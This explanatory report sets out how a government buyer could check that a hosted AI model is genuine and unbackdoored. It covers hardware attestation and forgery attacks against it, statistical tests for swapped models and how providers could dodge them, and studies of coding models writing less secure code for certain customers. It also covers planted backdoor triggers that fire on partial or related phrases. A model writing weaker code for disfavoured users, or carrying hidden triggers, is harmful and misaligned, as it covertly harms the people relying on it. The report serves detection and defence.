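If all 3,000 customers receive the same weights, containing a backdoor triggered by the name of the ministry's cable system, every customer's hash will match the log, including the ministry's. The log is still useful as evidence. Researchers can examine that exact release for years, and if one of them finds the trigger, the vendor cannot plausibly deny having shipped it. This works best when the weights are public, because few people can inspect secret weights.

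A log also cannot show what is running on somebody else's computer. For that, the ministry needs evidence from the computer itself.

### Remote attestation step by step

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, in which a program runs shielded from the rest of the machine, including the software that the machine's operator controls. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what is running in the protected area. For a model on the vendor's servers, the process could go like this:

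1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate vouching for the key.
2. When the vendor starts the protected area, the chip hashes the software it loads there. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. That software loads the model's weights and hashes them.
4. The ministry sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
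5. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge, the hash of the weights and a public key for an encrypted connection.
6. The ministry checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares both hashes with reference values. If everything matches, it sends its requests through the encrypted connection.

The challenge prevents the vendor from reusing an old report from a machine running the unaltered model, and the connection key prevents the vendor from showing the ministry one machine while answering from another.

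In step 2 the chip measures only the starting software, before the weights are loaded. The ministry therefore depends on that software to hash the weights correctly and then use those same weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the software hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every answer, because hashing 140 gigabytes for each question would be far too slow. The design's signed evidence ties each answer to the weights, the input and the system prompt that produced it, so a vendor could not secretly add an instruction to play down a subject.

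The ministry also needs to know which measurement to expect. If the serving software is open source, and compiling it always gives the same program, the ministry can compile it and calculate the measurement itself. If the software is secret, the vendor has to supply the measurement. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that the customer then learns only that "something with this digest is running", and must trust the vendor for everything else. A vendor that wants government customers to rely on attestation should therefore publish its serving software, even if it keeps the weights secret.

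Attestation can also link the identity check to a content check. Under the protocol in *Attestable Audits*, a protected machine runs a set of tests on a model and signs the result together with the model's hash. A protected machine that later serves the model will not start if the hash differs, and each answer comes with evidence linking it to the model and the test result. This would guard against a vendor running a different model from the one auditors examined.

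Imamura proposes something similar for secret software and notes that a developer could run many audits and disclose only the favourable results. A buyer should therefore specify which audits it requires. An audit that never includes the trigger will also give a backdoored model a clean result, and the hardware will sign it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior".

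### Chips that support it, and what it costs

Intel and AMD sell server processors that can protect and attest a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a larger one. Most of a large language model's computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia has added a confidential mode to its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), attestation from a Hopper GPU confirms that Nvidia made the chip and that it is running in this mode. This attestation does not identify the weights, so the ministry also needs evidence from the main processor.

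*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The connections between the chips are encrypted, and the GPUs release their keys only after the attestation checks succeed. With well-configured software, confidential mode reduced the speed of running a model by less than 1% on one GPU, about 1.5% on four and about 3% on eight. With some standard configurations, the reduction was 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower. These figures exclude the time needed for attestation and startup.

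Confidential mode adds almost no time to the calculations, and nearly all the delay comes from communication between chips. Sending one instruction to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of the usual 3.45, because the instruction travels through an encrypted channel. In a simulated model that needed about 181 instructions for each step of its output, the time per step rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software bundled the instructions, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

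Results on the older H100 are similar. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 8 billion weights ran 15% slower with one request at a time, but under 3% slower with 64 at once. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model of that size and close to zero for one with 70 billion weights. The slowdown is therefore a poor reason for a vendor to refuse attestation. Cai and colleagues considered adoption the main barrier, since a provider has to install the right hardware and agree to offer attestation.

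### Whom the buyer must still trust

Asad and colleagues list the assumptions a user of AMD's system has to make. AMD must have built the chips without backdoors, kept its master keys safe and written sound firmware, the software built into the chip. Whoever houses the machine must not physically attack it, and the software running in the protected area must be sound. The firmware assumption has already failed once. Researchers combined several flaws to extract the secret behind the signing key from first-generation chips, which allowed them to forge reports.

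A manufacturer that cooperated with an intelligence service could issue a valid certificate for a false report, much as Crypto AG supplied rigged machines under its own name. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so if the ministry buys a model from an American vendor, one government has legal power over both the vendor that might alter the model and the companies whose chips produce the attestation. Attestation still protects the ministry against a rogue employee, an intruder or a vendor acting alone.

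A zero-knowledge proof could, in principle, remove the need to trust the chip. It can show that an answer came from a model with a particular hash without revealing the weights, but it is far too slow for practical use with large models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that would need about 23 days to prepare the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and another 18 days to complete it. Similar methods can provide evidence about how a developer trained a model, which is a separate problem.

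Physical attacks are a more immediate concern. In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use hardware installed inside the server to extract secrets from the protected area. Schneier describes TEE.fail as a cheap, simple attack that defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. Someone who extracts a signing key this way can produce convincing reports that software is running when it is not. Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory and concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic.

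Someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestation report, so it matters who holds the machines. Attestation suits a customer who trusts the software but not the company hosting it, such as a hospital that runs its own program in a commercial cloud. The ministry, however, may mainly suspect the vendor. If the vendor also owns the servers, it has both the motive and the access to forge a report. If the ministry owns them, the vendor may fear that the ministry will use the same kind of attack to copy its secret weights. A data centre run by a company independent of both would suit them better.

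The ministry would then need to know that the machine is in that data centre. A standard attestation report contains no evidence of where the machine is or who can reach it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second statement, signed with the cloud provider's key, confirming that the machine is on the provider's premises. This assumes that the provider values its reputation too much to attack its own machines. The statement would give much less assurance if the vendor were also the cloud provider, as some of the largest vendors are.

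Even with these measures, attestation works better against ordinary cheating than against a determined state. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

When a hosted model comes without attestation, the ministry can send it questions and compare its answers with those of a reference copy. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the system prompt can specify the reply. Comparing answers word for word also fails, because models normally choose each token partly at random and so give different answers to the same question. Even when Cai and colleagues set models to pick the most likely token every time, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies across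 100 questions.

The tester therefore has to decide whether two sets of varied answers could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method for this. They put the same questions to both models many times and counted how often two answers to the same question had the same token in the same position. The distance between the models is

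agreement within the reference answers + agreement within the hosted answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets.

Suppose two 50-token answers from the reference copy agree in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the hosted model. If the models are the same, an answer from one and an answer from the other should also agree in about 12 positions, and the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If these mixed pairs agree in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Some difference will appear by chance, so the tester repeatedly compares the reference copy with itself and raises an alarm only when the distance between the reference copy and the hosted model is larger than 95% of those results, which keeps false alarms to about 5%.

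With 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as coming from a model.) It could also detect fine-tuning more than half the time after one round of training on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used passages from Wikipedia. This is somewhat encouraging for the ministry because it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning leaves traces even on subjects unrelated to the training examples, though an attacker would have reason to keep those traces small.

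In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Some of the eleven differed more than an entirely different model would have. The test could not show why, and compression or faulty software alone could explain a difference.

The method weakens quickly when a provider substitutes another model for only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed copy of the model, the detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

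### Allowing for numerical noise

Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. The order a GPU uses depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling. The tiny differences that result sometimes change which token is ranked most likely, which changes the rest of the answer. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, asking the same model the same question 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

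The Token-DiFR method removes most of the deliberate randomness. A model gives each possible next token a score. The serving software adds a random number to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. It generates these random numbers from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence, so a tester who knows the seed can reproduce them.

Suppose the reference copy gives "treaty" a score of 5.0 and "accord" 4.6, and the seed adds 0.2 to the first and 0.9 to the second. "Accord" wins by 5.5 to 5.2. The tester records a gap of zero if the hosted model wrote "accord" and 0.3 if it wrote "treaty". For the next position, the tester gives the reference copy the text so far, including the token the hosted model actually wrote, so one early difference does not invalidate the rest of the comparison. The reference copy can check a whole answer in one pass, which is much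 faster than writing it.

With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Smaller changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models tested, the smallest changes were hard to distinguish from the variation seen with an honest provider when the provider and the tester used different hardware.

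A second version, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The provider sends a compact summary of the model's internal activity with each answer, and the tester compares it with one from the reference copy. A match shows that the provider ran the right model over the text, but does not prove that the model wrote it. A provider could produce a briefing by other means and then pass it through the genuine model to obtain a matching summary. Token-DiFR checks the choice of words, but the provider must let the customer set the seed and disclose how it chooses tokens. Both versions require the weights, so only the vendor, or someone holding a reference copy, can use these tests on a secret model.

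*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs the weights but no seed or other help from the provider. The test uses the reference copy to score how improbable each answer's tokens are, relative to the level the copy predicts. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to raise or lower the scores of all their answers together. The test adjusts for this shared shift, then raises an alarm if too many answers still score more than three standard deviations above the predicted level. In the four versions of the experiment, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

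Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. They then replaced 10% of the answers with those of another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and the median detection rate was 99%. Gao and colleagues' test, adjusted to accept the same range of honest settings, detected none of the cases on which the two tests were compared. One audit cost less than 16 US cents in fees and took two to eight minutes of GPU time.

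The test did worst when the substitute closely resembled the real model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test detected it in 33% of cases in one set-up with short answers, rising to 62% with 400 requests. In another set-up with longer answers, it never detected more than 7% of cases, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. A copy of the current model with a small covert change might be even harder to detect. The test did regularly flag a service that openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. It might therefore detect a hidden prompt that affected every answer, but it could easily miss one that affected only answers on a single subject.

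### Why selective changes are hard to catch

An attacker who targets the ministry may need to change only a few answers, whereas a provider that replaces a model to save money has to do so often enough to make a profit. If the vendor alters one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 200 answers has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including an altered one. The ministry would need to check about 3,000 answers to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, a test like that of Mei and colleagues would not flag a single altered answer, because it ignores a handful of odd answers, which honest services also produce.

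The vendor can also try to recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could send test questions it recognises to the genuine model and everything else to a substitute. Karvonen and colleagues raise a similar problem with a form of Token-DiFR that works without a shared seed. This form requires the model to choose the most likely token every time. Ordinary users seldom need that setting, so a dishonest provider could behave honestly only when it sees it. The vendor could just as easily pick out requests from the ministry's account that look nothing like its normal work.

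The ministry's real requests make a better test. It could save them with the answers, then check a random sample against the reference copy. When the vendor answered a request, it would not know whether that answer would be checked. The ministry could check every answer about the cable system or a current negotiation, since checking an answer takes less computation than generating one. If the ministry had also chosen the sampling seeds, a sentence that the vendor had added or rewritten should contain several tokens that the reference copy would not have picked. A single changed word could still pass as numerical noise, because the method is most reliable when it averages over thousands of tokens. Requests about the cable system or a negotiation would also be among the ministry's most sensitive, so the reference copy would have to run somewhere the ministry trusted with them.

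Honest errors can be large, so the ministry should require the vendor to reproduce any answer that raises an alarm and identify its cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's serving software that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into its models' English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. They also cite tests of companies hosting the Kimi K2 model, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61 to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used software tools.

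None of these checks helps if the backdoor is in the common copy. A request that names the cable system then triggers the hidden behaviour in the reference copy too, so both models write the same flawed code.

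## Testing whether a model treats one customer worse

The ministry can begin a content check without access to the weights. In a paired test, it gives the model the same task many times, changes only the description of the customer, and compares the quality of the results. Social scientists study discrimination the same way, by sending employers identical CVs under different names.

Testers need to repeat each request because the same model can answer it with sound code once and flawed code the next time. A single pair of answers therefore can't show whether the model treats one customer worse.

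Computer code suits this method because testers can define a flaw and count how often it appears. A briefing is harder to score, but the ministry could give the model a long document containing 20 important facts and count how many appear in the summary. It could then check whether that number falls when the summary is for someone who works for the ministry.

The prompts being compared must differ only in the customer's identity. Some prompts in the Booz Allen study described below introduce the user as an engineer at an American defence contractor who takes pride in "hardened" code and must meet military security standards. The neutral prompt does not mention security, so any difference in the model's responses could come from the security language. The study therefore also used short phrases such as "for a United States federal agency", which add little beyond the customer's identity.

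### Three tests of Chinese coding models

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a paired test by CrowdStrike, an American security company. The company's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer, including one that named nobody. They sent each combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. They ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

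R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Its code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the work.

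The researchers then asked R1 for a complete website for Uyghur users, with accounts and an administrator's page. The site worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. When the researchers repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. Versions for a football fan club had milder problems.

In May 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the US government, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. In one comparison, the models had to build an administrator's console, either for an unnamed user or for a US government agency. Naming the agency raised the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder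 by 130%. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose less, one by 20% and the other by 5%. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's.

Booz Allen's technical appendix describes eight coding tasks and 27 trigger conditions, including one that named no customer. The firm made 3,389 runs in English and Mandarin but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, because the models refused many requests. Its published findings cover the English prompts.

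Booz Allen also tested refusals with pairs of requests that differed only in the country concerned. In one pair, one request was for software to detect a Chinese state hacking group and the other was for the same software to detect a Russian one. This is a good control, because a model that avoids military or government work should refuse both. According to the appendix, the Chinese models accepted every Russian version and refused every Chinese one. That is hard to reconcile with the average refusal rates Help Net Security gives for tasks Beijing would oppose, which range from 8% for DeepSeek to 80% for MiniMax.

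Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models, published a narrower but stricter test in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly asked a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, which had to let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. The model built 190 apps for each of three customers: an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 for neutral customers, where the prompt named either nobody or a football fan club. Hirundo then attacked the running apps with working exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark.

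The company repeated the whole test on a copy of the model from which it had tried to remove political training associated with the Chinese Communist Party. The fullest set of results appears in a Russian news report, Antipov's (2026) *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (roughly, "Hidden communism in the lines of code, or ordinary clumsiness?").

| Comparison | Original model | Modified model |
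|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps: American contractor against Chinese contractor | 70% against 59% | 56% against 55% |
| Apps that leak secrets: Hong Kong group against neutral customers | 47% against 37% | 26% against 30% |
| Hackable apps when the prompt also asked for secure code: American contractor against neutral customers | 74% against 59% | 49% against 48% |

The main flaw was that the app checked whether a user had logged in but not whether the requested secret belonged to that user, so anyone with an account could read everyone else's secrets. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the better result was poor, since more than half of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable too. Such code needs further checks before use, whoever the customer is.

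### Judges, scanners and exploits

The three studies measured different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Booz Allen reported a 130% rise in a vulnerability score that combines several methods. Hirundo counted how many apps an attacker could break into, and by that measure the American contractor's apps were 19% worse than the Chinese contractor's.

CrowdStrike used another language model as a judge to rate each answer from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human expert rated 85 of these answers, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. A 9% error rate has little effect on a paired test if errors are equally common for every customer. But code for a Uyghur group may include the group's name in page titles or comments, which could affect the judge's ratings. Testers can reduce this risk by removing such names before the code is rated.

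There is evidence that models react to names in this way. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate identical policies and changed only which power supported them. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the policies an average score of 80.5 out of 100 when the United States supported them and 66.6 when China did.

Automatic scanners avoid that problem but can miss most of the flaws. Hirundo ran the scanner Semgrep, with rules from Meta, on 1,840 apps. According to Antipov, it flagged two, while the exploits worked on 1,144. Scanners mostly look for code patterns known to be dangerous. They are poor at detecting a missing check on who owns a secret, because they have no information about what the app is supposed to protect.

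A weak code scanner can make a biased model look fair. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested whether describing the user's background changed the code written by models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scanner Bandit flagged only 40 issues, in under 0.2% of the outputs, and they did not cluster around any type of user. The models may have treated all users alike, or the scanner may have found too few issues to show a difference.

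Exploits give the most convincing evidence because each success shows a usable flaw. But they cover only the attacks in the test kit and require a running app. Hirundo counted every app that ran and let users sign up and log in, while BaxBench's ranking counts only apps that pass a full test of their functions. Luria explains that the stricter rule would have excluded most of this small model's apps.

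Refusals can also distort the results. If a model refuses the hardest tasks for one customer but attempts them for another, the first customer's code comes from easier tasks and may look safer. This is a serious concern because Booz Allen's vulnerability results are based on less than a third of its runs. A tester should report refusals separately and compare code only on tasks that the model completed for both customers.

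### How likely the gap is to be chance

The Hirundo study gives enough numbers to work out how much its main result could owe to luck. The model built 190 apps for each contractor, of which 70% and 59% were hackable, a gap of 11 percentage points. The standard error measures how much a gap like this typically varies from one repetition of the test to another. For two proportions, it is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 190) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

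Dividing the gap by the standard error gives a *z* score of 11 ÷ 4.9, or about 2.25. If the model treated both contractors the same, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 2.4% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 5%, so this gap is significant, though not by much. The data are reasonably consistent with a gap of anywhere from about 1 to 21 points.

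The same calculation gives a *z* of about 2.3 for each of the other two gaps in the original model. The evidence from all three gaps is suggestive but not overwhelming.

If the true gap is 11 points, a replication with 190 apps per contractor would reach significance only about six times in ten, so one failure would not refute the finding. Raising that rate to eight in ten would take about 290 apps per contractor. Detecting a 2-point gap equally reliably would take more than 9,000 apps per customer.

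The evidence that Hirundo's modification removed the gap is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The difference between the contractors fell from 11 points to 1, but that 10-point change combines the random variation in four sets of apps, so its standard error is about 7 points. The resulting *z* is about 1.4, well short of statistical significance. The modification may well have worked, but this comparison does not establish it.

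### What happens when testers try many customers

At the usual 5% threshold, one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance even if the model treats everyone the same. If Booz Allen compared each of its 26 named conditions with the baseline, it would get about 1.3 false alarms per model on average. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 74% if the comparisons were independent. CrowdStrike's 120 named descriptions would produce about six per model.

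The Tibetan control system illustrates the problem. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each description, from 50 tasks repeated five times. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, a simple calculation gives a *z* of about 2.2 for the rise to 27.2%. That would be reasonable evidence if CrowdStrike had chosen this comparison in advance, but it is unremarkable for one of the largest results among 120. The largest of many results also tends to exaggerate the true effect, because chance contributes to its size. CrowdStrike's broader finding is stronger because it does not depend on a single phrase. Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong each appeared with several kinds of organisation.

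Booz Allen's published figures are harder to assess because the firm gives no margins of error. Its 1,016 scored runs come to about 200 per model, or seven or eight per condition if spread evenly over the 27 conditions, before any division by task or language. The firm repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the important comparisons may have had more runs. Even 15 runs on each side would leave a wide margin of error. There could be a real rise, but its true size could be far from the reported 130%.

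Hirundo compared fewer customers, but its three headline results use different pairs of customers and different types of flaw. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, so two types of flaw give 12 possible comparisons, and including the request for secure code would add more. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Even if we count only the three headline results, each p-value would need to be below 1.7%, and none quite is.

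Luck is a less likely explanation for two other reasons. Booz Allen had already named Qwen3-Coder as the worst of its five models with American government customers, so Hirundo had reason to expect the direction of the result. Hirundo's three comparisons also used separate sets of apps, and all three found a gap in the same direction. The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Hirundo's result may also be unusual. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that Hirundo chose its task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. That choice need not create a false result if the company built new apps for the main test, but the other ten tasks would probably show smaller gaps.

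The ministry can avoid much of this difficulty by testing in two rounds. It could first run a small test on many customers, pick the few that seem to be treated worst, and write down exactly what it expects to find. It would then run a larger test on those few, using new answers, and leave the first round out of the significance calculation. If it tests 20 customers in a single round instead, the corrected threshold is 0.25%, and it would need about 560 apps per customer to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap.

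### Deliberate design or political training

None of the three studies shows that anyone intended the model to write bad code. Booz Allen says it did not see models inserting backdoors and has no proof that the flaws were intentional. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to produce insecure code. Luria still describes these two studies as early evidence of backdoors. But according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, Hirundo concedes in the appendix to its own study that it cannot tell whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

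CrowdStrike suggests that the worse code is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens national unity. Training a model to follow these rules may teach it to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad. The model may then behave badly in general when a coding request mentions such a group, including by writing worse code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment and have observed it in other models trained on a narrow form of bad behaviour.

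The pattern fits this explanation fairly well. The names that made R1's code worse are mostly ones that Chinese censors treat as sensitive, and the flaws are ordinary mistakes that any attacker could exploit. A saboteur would also gain little from a model that leaves 59% of a Chinese defence contractor's apps open to attack, whereas Crypto AG sold friendly governments a secure version. But Crypto AG's owners also disguised their flaws as human error, so a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake doesn't prove the vendor is innocent.

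Hirundo's modified model offers another clue about the gap's cause. Antipov reports that, by the company's account, the retraining used no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions from the test. If removing political training also removes the gap, the gap probably came from that training, because a separately planted backdoor would be less likely to disappear. This argument depends on the repair having worked, which the figures only weakly support. In another comparison, the modified model still did worse for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the model was now reacting to the type of organisation instead of its country.

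Some of the evidence for deliberate degradation comes from the models' written reasoning. In one case Booz Allen describes, MiniMax cited a rule against military work, then wrote the code anyway, with more errors than usual. The firm sees this as poor work behind a polite answer. One example cannot show that the rule caused the errors, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

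A tester who runs published weights on their own machines, with no outside filter, and finds a real difference has shown that the weakness is in the weights. CrowdStrike did this for R1 in 2025, before the Hirundo work that Luria presents as the first proof. Hirundo's modification of the model adds a hint about which part of the training was responsible.

Intent matters when the ministry decides whether to keep dealing with the vendor, but much less for the code already running in the cable system, because an attacker can use an accidental flaw just as well as a planted one.

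All three firms had a commercial interest in finding a problem, so independent replication would be especially valuable. CrowdStrike sells security software, and Hirundo sells the kind of repair it tested. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and used its findings to call for a ban on Chinese models in US government work. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication of Hirundo's work by 1 November 2026, and no response from the Qwen team. Three days earlier, Antipov had written that an independent check cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. Other laboratories can repeat the test because the original model, the modified model and BaxBench are all public.

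### Western models and official tests

A fair investigation would apply the same test to American and European models. CrowdStrike ran its prompts through two Western open models, but published little about them beyond their baseline rates and whether they would write code for Falun Gong. Booz Allen's list of customers includes a Chinese central government agency, but its published figures omit Claude's result for that agency. There seems to be no published study of whether an American model writes worse code for governments that the US government distrusts.

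Booz Allen presents Claude's improvement for the US government as reassuring. The improvement may be innocent, since any mention of a government agency might encourage more careful code. But if it is specific to American agencies, a third country's ministry is getting less secure code. Testing the same model with a French, Brazilian and Indian agency would distinguish between the two possibilities.

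Chupilkin's experiment shows that Western models can treat countries differently without being instructed to. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave policies an average score of 72.0 when the United States or the European Union supported them, 54.5 when China did and 56.9 when Russia did. Google's Gemini gave 85.0 with American support and 36.2 with Russian support. DeepSeek's model showed no significant differences when it gave only a number, but when it also had to justify its rating, it gave 74.8 with American support and 61.5 with Chinese support.

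A Chinese developer is unlikely to have trained its model to distrust China, so DeepSeek's result makes accidental bias more plausible. The experiment used only ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter, and it measured ratings, not code. It is still relevant to the ministry's analysts, who might ask a model to compare proposals from several countries. Asking for an explanation changed the result, so it may be worth testing a model both with and without that request.

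Official American tests have concentrated on weaknesses other than unequal treatment of customers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing commercial AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safety limits, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in the material they were working on. In a separate test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. These tests compared different models under the same conditions, so a model could do well on all of them while still treating one government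 worse. A paired test looks for that by comparing how one model treats different customers.

### Identities the tester does not try

A paired test can find only differences linked to identities that the tester includes. CrowdStrike's lists contained 25 descriptions of an organisation and nine of a place or group, counting the blank option in each. That allows 225 combinations, and the company tried 121 of them. Adding 20 possible project names would raise the total to 4,500, and an attacker could choose from far more names than that.

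The Chinese models reacted to names that an outsider could easily guess, such as Tibet or an American defence contractor. If the trigger were instead the internal name of the cable system, every test using the phrase "a foreign ministry" could give a normal result.

The ministry can improve its chances of detecting worse treatment by testing the model with its own real project titles, file paths, letterheads and job descriptions, preferably on its own machines so that the vendor does not learn them. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the ministry should also send identical requests through its official account and through one the vendor cannot connect to it.

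Even then, the trigger might be something nobody at the ministry thinks of as identifying the ministry, such as a supplier's name combined with a particular date. Finding such a trigger would require a search that does not depend on guessing the right words.

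## Searching a model for hidden triggers and loyalties

Even a short trigger can take too long to find by trying every possibility. If the trigger is eight random letters and digits, with capitals counted separately, there are 62 options for each character and 62⁸, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴, possible strings. Trying them all would take about seven years at a million prompts a second, and about 7,000 years at a thousand a second. Triggers made of ordinary words are not much easier to find. Three words from a vocabulary of 30,000 make 2.7 × 10¹³ combinations, and an attacker can pick words that look natural in a diplomatic cable.

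The tester would also have to recognise the hidden behaviour, which may look like an ordinary mistake.

Random testing gives a limited guarantee. If *n* randomly chosen requests all get normal answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the hidden behaviour affects less than about 3/*n* of such requests. For 30,000 of the ministry's requests from last year, that limit is one in 10,000. But if the trigger is the code name of a negotiation that begins next spring, none of last year's requests will contain it, so checking more of them will not reveal the behaviour.

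The trading firm Jane Street ran a contest to find backdoors it had planted in three models of 671 billion weights each. Contestants had the full weights and could use methods other than prompting. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how one contestant started with an automated assistant, which sent the models a wide variety of prompts but did not find the triggers.

### Triggers that work when only partly right

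Many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger, which makes them easier to find. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) by giving backdoored models random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion weights often responded to fragments of three or more tokens, and a third model was less sensitive to fragments.

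Words related to a trigger can also activate a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that responded to phrases referring to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of attempts, although neither name was part of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports harmful responses to words other than the original triggers.

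If the first four characters of the eight-character string were enough, the tester would need to try only 62⁴, or about 15 million, possibilities. At a thousand prompts a second, that would take about four hours. The ministry could also try the names of other ministries' cable systems, in case a backdoor aimed at its own system responds to similar names. It should not rely on this, because Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses.

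### What auditors found in models with a planted loyalty

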